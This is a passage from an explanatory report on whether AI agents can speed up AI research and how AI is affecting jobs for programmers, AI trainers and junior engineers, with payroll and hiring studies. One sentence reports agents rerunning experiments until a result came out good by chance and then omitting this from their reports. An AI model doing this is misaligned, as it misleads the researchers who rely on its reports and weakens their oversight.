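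How much this matters depends on the choice of formula, which existing data can hardly test. In Kwa's and Cotra's formulas, labour can replace experiments without limit. In the AI Futures Model, the two are slightly less interchangeable. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour on the same compute multiplies research effort by 3.2 in Kwa's and Cotra's kind of formula and by 2.9 in the AI Futures Model's, a difference far too small to detect in records of a company's progress. But as labour grows without limit, effort also does so in the first kind, while in the second it levels off at about 100 times its starting level. Kwa defends the simpler version by arguing that very large gains are plausible and that the ratio of labour to compute won't change enough by the mid-2030s to matter much.

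Kaplan's account offers some support to each side. If better algorithms produced most of the recent gains, AI researchers who find such algorithms could have a large effect without larger training runs. But Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, as one would expect if experiments are the constraint.

Research judgement may be another obstacle. Researchers with good judgement need less compute because they run fewer unhelpful experiments. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched the judgement of human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks the bottleneck could instead be "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether agents reason soundly and do what people intend. Consistent with that concern, some agents have rerun experiments until they got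 a good result by chance, then left this out of their reports.

Early gains from AI agents may also be the easy ones, so a burst of progress when agents arrive need not continue. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can't reach the upper branches will pick many apples on its first day and few after that. Several prominent researchers have observed that agents have so far made only the easy improvements.

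A new algorithm helps only after someone has trained a model with it. When the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Halstead also allowed a 25% chance that, because of unknown delays, getting from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything would take at least six months. Delays that long would slow an explosion but not prevent it.

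### The observation that would separate the views

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress blamed a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, those who expect fast progress see it compounding, while those who expect slow progress see the easy tasks running out.

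A record of how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes, and how much experiment compute it uses, would be harder to explain away. If research by AI compounds, each doubling should take less time than the last, even when experiment compute grows no faster than before. If chips are the constraint, doublings should speed up only when the supply of chips grows faster. If judgement is the constraint, agents should run many more experiments with little effect on the pace of doublings. In the earlier example, with experiment compute fixed, three doublings took 11 months in the explosive case and nearly 17 in the slowing one, so about a year of good data could be enough to distinguish the two extremes.

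*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

These scores come from models straight after pre-training, so the later training that makes reasoning models can't explain the change. They also weaken nostalgebraist's argument from OpenAI's public test scores, which showed no second acceleration. But larger training runs also lower the loss, and the change came about four months before OpenAI's agents began to log more working time than its staff, which is early for agents to have been the main cause.

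Separating these causes would also require knowing, for each period, how much compute was used to train each model and how much researchers used for experiments. The training compute is needed to measure algorithmic efficiency from the loss. The companies have both figures. Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, and is eager to develop shared measures with other companies.

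## Employment data on the people who train, maintain and build AI

If AI systems are taking over the work of building AI, employers should eventually need fewer people for it, unless the lower cost leads them to do much more of it. Employment data can help show which is happening. But the number of jobs, a beginner's chance of getting one, and the content of the work can change independently, so an occupation can keep growing even after it has almost stopped hiring beginners.

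Employment data are best for programmers. Most of them never work on an AI system, but maintaining one takes the same skills. There is less information about the people who teach AI, and very little about AI researchers.

### From rating answers to writing tests

The "trainers" that consultants predicted in 2017 exist, and some are highly paid. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate, and *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports pay of $100 an hour or more for specialists.

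Their work differs from that of the early raters. To train ChatGPT, companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write helpful replies and score the model's answers, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). This training produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write similar tests for other fields.

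One worker in the feature, Katya, joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and a rubric, a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. An AI rater can apply such a rubric to any number of answers, so people now do less of the grading but still set the criteria. The advertisement that led Katya to this work offered $45 an hour or more, so three hours on one rubric would cost at least $135. That is the price of about 200 human labels in Lee and colleagues' 2023 experiment, where each cost about $0.67, but it is still cheap if a model uses the rubric to score thousands of answers.

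Agents also need practice environments, such as a mock office with files, software and a program that checks whether the agent finished the job. People build many of these environments. RSI-Dojo, which generates practice tasks in post-training, suggests that AI can take over some of that work too.

Mercor, the company that hired Katya, began in 2023 by matching overseas engineers with technology firms. It switched to training-data work when AI developers kept asking for experts, and by 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. About 30,000 professionals now work through it each week, but their work adds up to far fewer full-time jobs. If they averaged ten hours a week, for example, it would equal 7,500 full-time jobs.

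The work is also insecure. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after Katya started and cancelled it a few days later. Katya later received an offer on a Sunday evening and was asked to attend an online briefing 45 minutes after signing. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), these workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees. Some of the industry's growth may therefore reflect a shortage of better jobs.

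Expert work does not guarantee job security either. In early December 2026, Scale AI laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, whose specialists help improve models for companies including OpenAI and Google (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). The company said it was restructuring the team and still investing in the business, so the cuts are not evidence that AI had replaced those people.

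### How a payroll study compares jobs

Payroll records don't show why a company didn't hire someone, so economists compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect less. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025. The 2026 version uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026.

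Each occupation gets an exposure score for how much of its work a language model could speed up. A task counts fully if a model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into five groups by this score, with software development in the most exposed.

They then follow workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. The shortfall in exposed jobs is therefore

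$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

The 19% figure is the gap between actual employment and what it would have been if exposed jobs had kept pace, so it doesn't mean that 19% of jobs were lost. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, by the same measure. Older workers show no comparable gap, which is evidence against a general slump in the exposed occupations.

Employment of young software developers fell by close to 20% in absolute terms, while employment of older developers in the same firms grew by 6 to 12%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) takes both figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

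Across all exposed occupations, employers mainly hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell most where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax rules

*Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, argues that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the early decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees for companies.

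They also explain how an ordinary hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 loses 25% of its members, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

Ageing alone can't explain a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs, though. Hiring must also have slowed more in exposed jobs, and higher interest rates could have caused that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this explanation and others by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth since November 2022 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

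| Adjusted for | Gap at ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Gap at ages 35–40 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −1.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 1.4 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates predates 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that the decline starts later when the estimates account for changes in hiring at each firm, which fits an AI explanation better. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that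 those estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

Education is the bigger problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. The education adjustment is appropriate if graduates are struggling because the pandemic left them less well prepared, but it hides part of AI's effect if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

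Over-hiring is another possible cause. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, told CIO Dive that overstaffing after the pandemic partly explains the weak market for technology workers. The longer payroll records help show how much over-hiring could explain. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell 30 points. The fall had erased the gain by November 2022, and the other 17 points came afterwards.

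A change in US tax law in 2022 also made programmers more expensive, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software straight away. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get nearly the same result when they leave out computer occupations, so the tax rule cannot explain the general pattern. The rule could still have reduced the number of jobs for programmers, because that test excludes them.

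Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, look at programmers directly. These Federal Reserve economists predict how fast coding jobs would grow if coders remained a constant share of each industry's workforce:

$$\text{predicted growth} = \sum_i (\text{share of coders in industry } i) \times (\text{growth of industry } i)$$

Crane and Soto find that coding jobs are still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than before ChatGPT, after allowing for industry trends. To allow for those trends, they predict how fast coding jobs would grow if they kept pace with the industries that employ coders. If 40% of coders worked in an industry growing by 5% and the rest in industries growing by 1%, the prediction would be 2.6%, and any shortfall would be specific to coders. This method removes the effect of high interest rates if those rates shrink all jobs in an industry equally,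 but it would not remove the effect of a tax on software development, which falls mainly on coders.

History gives another reason for caution. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use public data to compare the changes for four groups up to the end of 2025: young and older workers, in exposed and other industries. In logarithms, where −0.10 means a fall of roughly 10%, the comparison is

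$$\underbrace{(-0.143 - 0.082)}_{\text{young: exposed minus other}} - \underbrace{(0.023 - 0.070)}_{\text{older: exposed minus other}} = -0.178$$

Young workers in exposed industries fell about 16% behind. But the same calculation gives −0.168 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and −0.193 for the 2008–09 recession, neither of which involved language models. Older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns. This time their employment seems to have held steady or grown slightly, which fits the idea that AI replaces beginners, but Meng and Chen's estimate for older workers is too imprecise to prove it.

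The gap is also much larger in the ADP payroll records than in the American Community Survey, at 13.2 points compared with 2.2 by 2024. But in professional, information and financial services, where most technology workers should be, the two sources nearly agree, at 23.1 and 21.3 points.

### Companies that bought an AI assistant

The strongest evidence that AI itself reduces hiring is Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). They studied 5,414 companies that already stored their code with GitHub when it began selling its Copilot assistant to businesses in January 2023. Large companies find it easiest to buy new software during a scheduled contract review. GitHub had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so a company with an early review was more likely to get Copilot early for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

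A year after their reviews, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. If Copilot caused the whole difference, the effect on companies that adopted because of the review must be about five times as large in logarithms:

$$\frac{-0.079}{0.20} \approx -0.40, \qquad 1 - e^{-0.40} \approx 33\%$$

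Raymond and Dillon's preferred estimate, from quarterly data, is a 29% fall in hiring, or about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55. The margin of error is wide, from a fall of about 61% to a rise of 9%. Departures did not increase, and the total number of technical staff did not measurably change.

Copilot is a likely cause because reviews held before its launch had no effect on hiring, and companies kept hiring accountants as before. Companies hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers but no fewer experienced ones. The experienced engineers they hired had 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have an advanced degree.

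Even so, Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to wider causes than AI. At companies that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Their data end in June 2025, and the Copilot they studied mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, so today's agents could have a much larger effect.

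Other studies have different results. Meng and Chen cite one that links Copilot to more hiring of entry-level engineers, and a Danish one that finds no decline in employment among young workers due to AI adoption. Early adopters in Raymond and Dillon's sample were already hiring more people before Copilot arrived, so simply comparing them with other companies would make the tool look better for jobs than it was.

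### Vacancies and computing students

US advertisements for software developers rose by 14% in the year to April 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research group. If AI were simply replacing programmers, vacancies should have kept falling as agents improved. In June, advertisements were still 27.5% below their level of early 2020, and the recovery may already have ended. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled and that hiring by technology companies was growing mostly outside software.

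More than 47% of software job advertisements mention AI, according to Fortune (2026). This is weak evidence of new kinds of jobs, since an employer may simply expect ordinary developers to use AI. It is better evidence that the work itself has changed, as workers' own accounts suggest.

Students seem to have noticed the weak job market for beginners. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year US colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment barely changed, and enrolment in health courses at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%.

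The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions costs, new limits on federal loans to graduate students and uncertainty about AI as influences on this year's enrolment. The loan limits can't explain the fall among undergraduates, and high costs should have reduced enrolment in health courses too. Worry about jobs is the most likely reason. But enrolment reflects students' expectations, which may come from the same headlines everyone else reads. The fall will mainly affect employment in a few years, when fewer computing graduates look for work.

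### Researchers at the AI companies

These studies provide little information about the people who do AI research. ADP removes employers' names from its records, so economists can't identify OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers at the leading companies are also too few to affect national totals. The available information covers how these companies work but includes little about their vacancies or pay.

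Employment data suggests that AI companies still want people. In calculating research speed, Cotra assumes that these companies have kept hiring at roughly the old rate, even as their staff report a large uplift from AI. OpenAI's records show how both can be true. In August, it recorded 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so people accounted for only 24% of the working time, but the ratio would be the same if OpenAI had just doubled both its staff and its agents.

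Spending on agents could eventually compete with hiring. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of models adds up to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, and each researcher in the top tenth uses at least $1.75 million worth. A company that gets more from extra agents than from extra staff may prefer to pay very high salaries to a few people who direct agents well. Beginners would be most at risk from that choice, since OpenAI's first milestone for automated research was an automated intern.

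### Whether new technical jobs make up for lost ones

A rough calculation tests the claim that AI creates enough technical jobs to replace those it removes. Crane and Soto report that software developers made up 1.37% of US employment in 2022, or about 2.2 million people. If their jobs have grown by 3 points a year less than they otherwise would have, the shortfall grows by about 65,000 jobs a year and reaches nearly 200,000 after three years.

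Mercor's 30,000 weekly workers equal less than half of one year's shortfall, and many of them are not programmers or work only part-time. Other firms also hire people to train AI, but making up the shortfall would take many times the full-time hours that Mercor provides. The shortfall may overstate the harm from AI, since some of it could have other causes. It also consists of jobs that employers never created, while the total number of coders kept rising. The evidence so far therefore supports neither the claim that new AI jobs have made up the difference nor the claim that programming is disappearing.

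### Cheaper research and the demand for people

Whether demand for people recovers depends on how much more software and research companies want once it becomes cheaper. Raymond and Dillon use a simple identity for the labour $L$ that a company needs from one group, such as junior engineers:

$$L = \frac{mT}{a}$$

Here $T$ is the total amount of work, $m$ is the group's share of it, and $a$ is how much work each person does. Suppose AI doubles $a$ for everyone, the company takes on 50% more work, and juniors' share of that work falls from 30% to 20%. The company then needs half as many juniors and 86% as many seniors as before. If the amount of work triples instead, with the same shift in shares, it needs as many juniors as before and 71% more seniors.

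Optimists expect $T$ to grow a lot. Crane and Soto think this is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. Anthropic's 800 small repairs, which the company says nobody would otherwise have made, show that plenty of work used to cost too much to do. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter sceptical of sudden change, says companies need their experienced staff's unwritten knowledge to use AI effectively. It expects companies to shrink teams by not replacing people who leave, which fits the data on hiring.

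Pessimists reply that AI will keep reducing the share of work left for people. If people do 20% of each project, a company must run five times as many projects to need the same amount of human labour, and fifty times as many if they do 2%. The number of ordinary software projects might grow that much, because another small program needs little more than a server. Expanding AI research that much would be harder, because experiments need chips. Cheaper research would create no demand for human researchers if AI reaches what Cotra calls supremacy, the point where work goes faster without people.

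The optimistic argument is therefore weaker for research than for programming. It is plausible for the next few years, while agents still need someone to choose their tasks and check their results, but it depends on this choosing and checking remaining difficult for machines.

### Training seniors without junior posts

Companies have usually trained programmers by giving them simple work. Beginners fix small bugs, see why some repairs fail, and gradually learn how a large system fits together. Their work covers part of the cost of training them. If an AI agent does that work for less, the company bears the full cost of training, and a competitor may hire the programmer as soon as the training ends. Each company therefore has a reason to recruit experienced programmers instead, though companies cannot all do this indefinitely.

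*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* warns that the damage would appear late, because a junior developer who learns too little in 2025 would not normally take on senior design work until 2030 to 2035. Beginners also cannot skip coding and just learn to direct agents, because writing precise instructions for a program requires understanding how programs work. The paper recommends teaching coding and directing agents together from the start.

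Losing some junior posts does not necessarily mean losing as many future seniors. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) argues that AI is reshaping junior roles in South Korea but admits that the link between AI and the fall in junior hiring is hard to prove. Young people whom large companies turn away may learn at smaller ones, or in technical jobs with less coding, where Raymond and Dillon found no clear decline. AI may also help beginners learn faster, as some senior engineers at Anthropic have observed.

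A shortage of senior engineers will hardly slow AI development if AI can do everything they do by 2030. Otherwise, the shortage will affect the checking of agents' work, which is the work companies already find hardest to keep up with.
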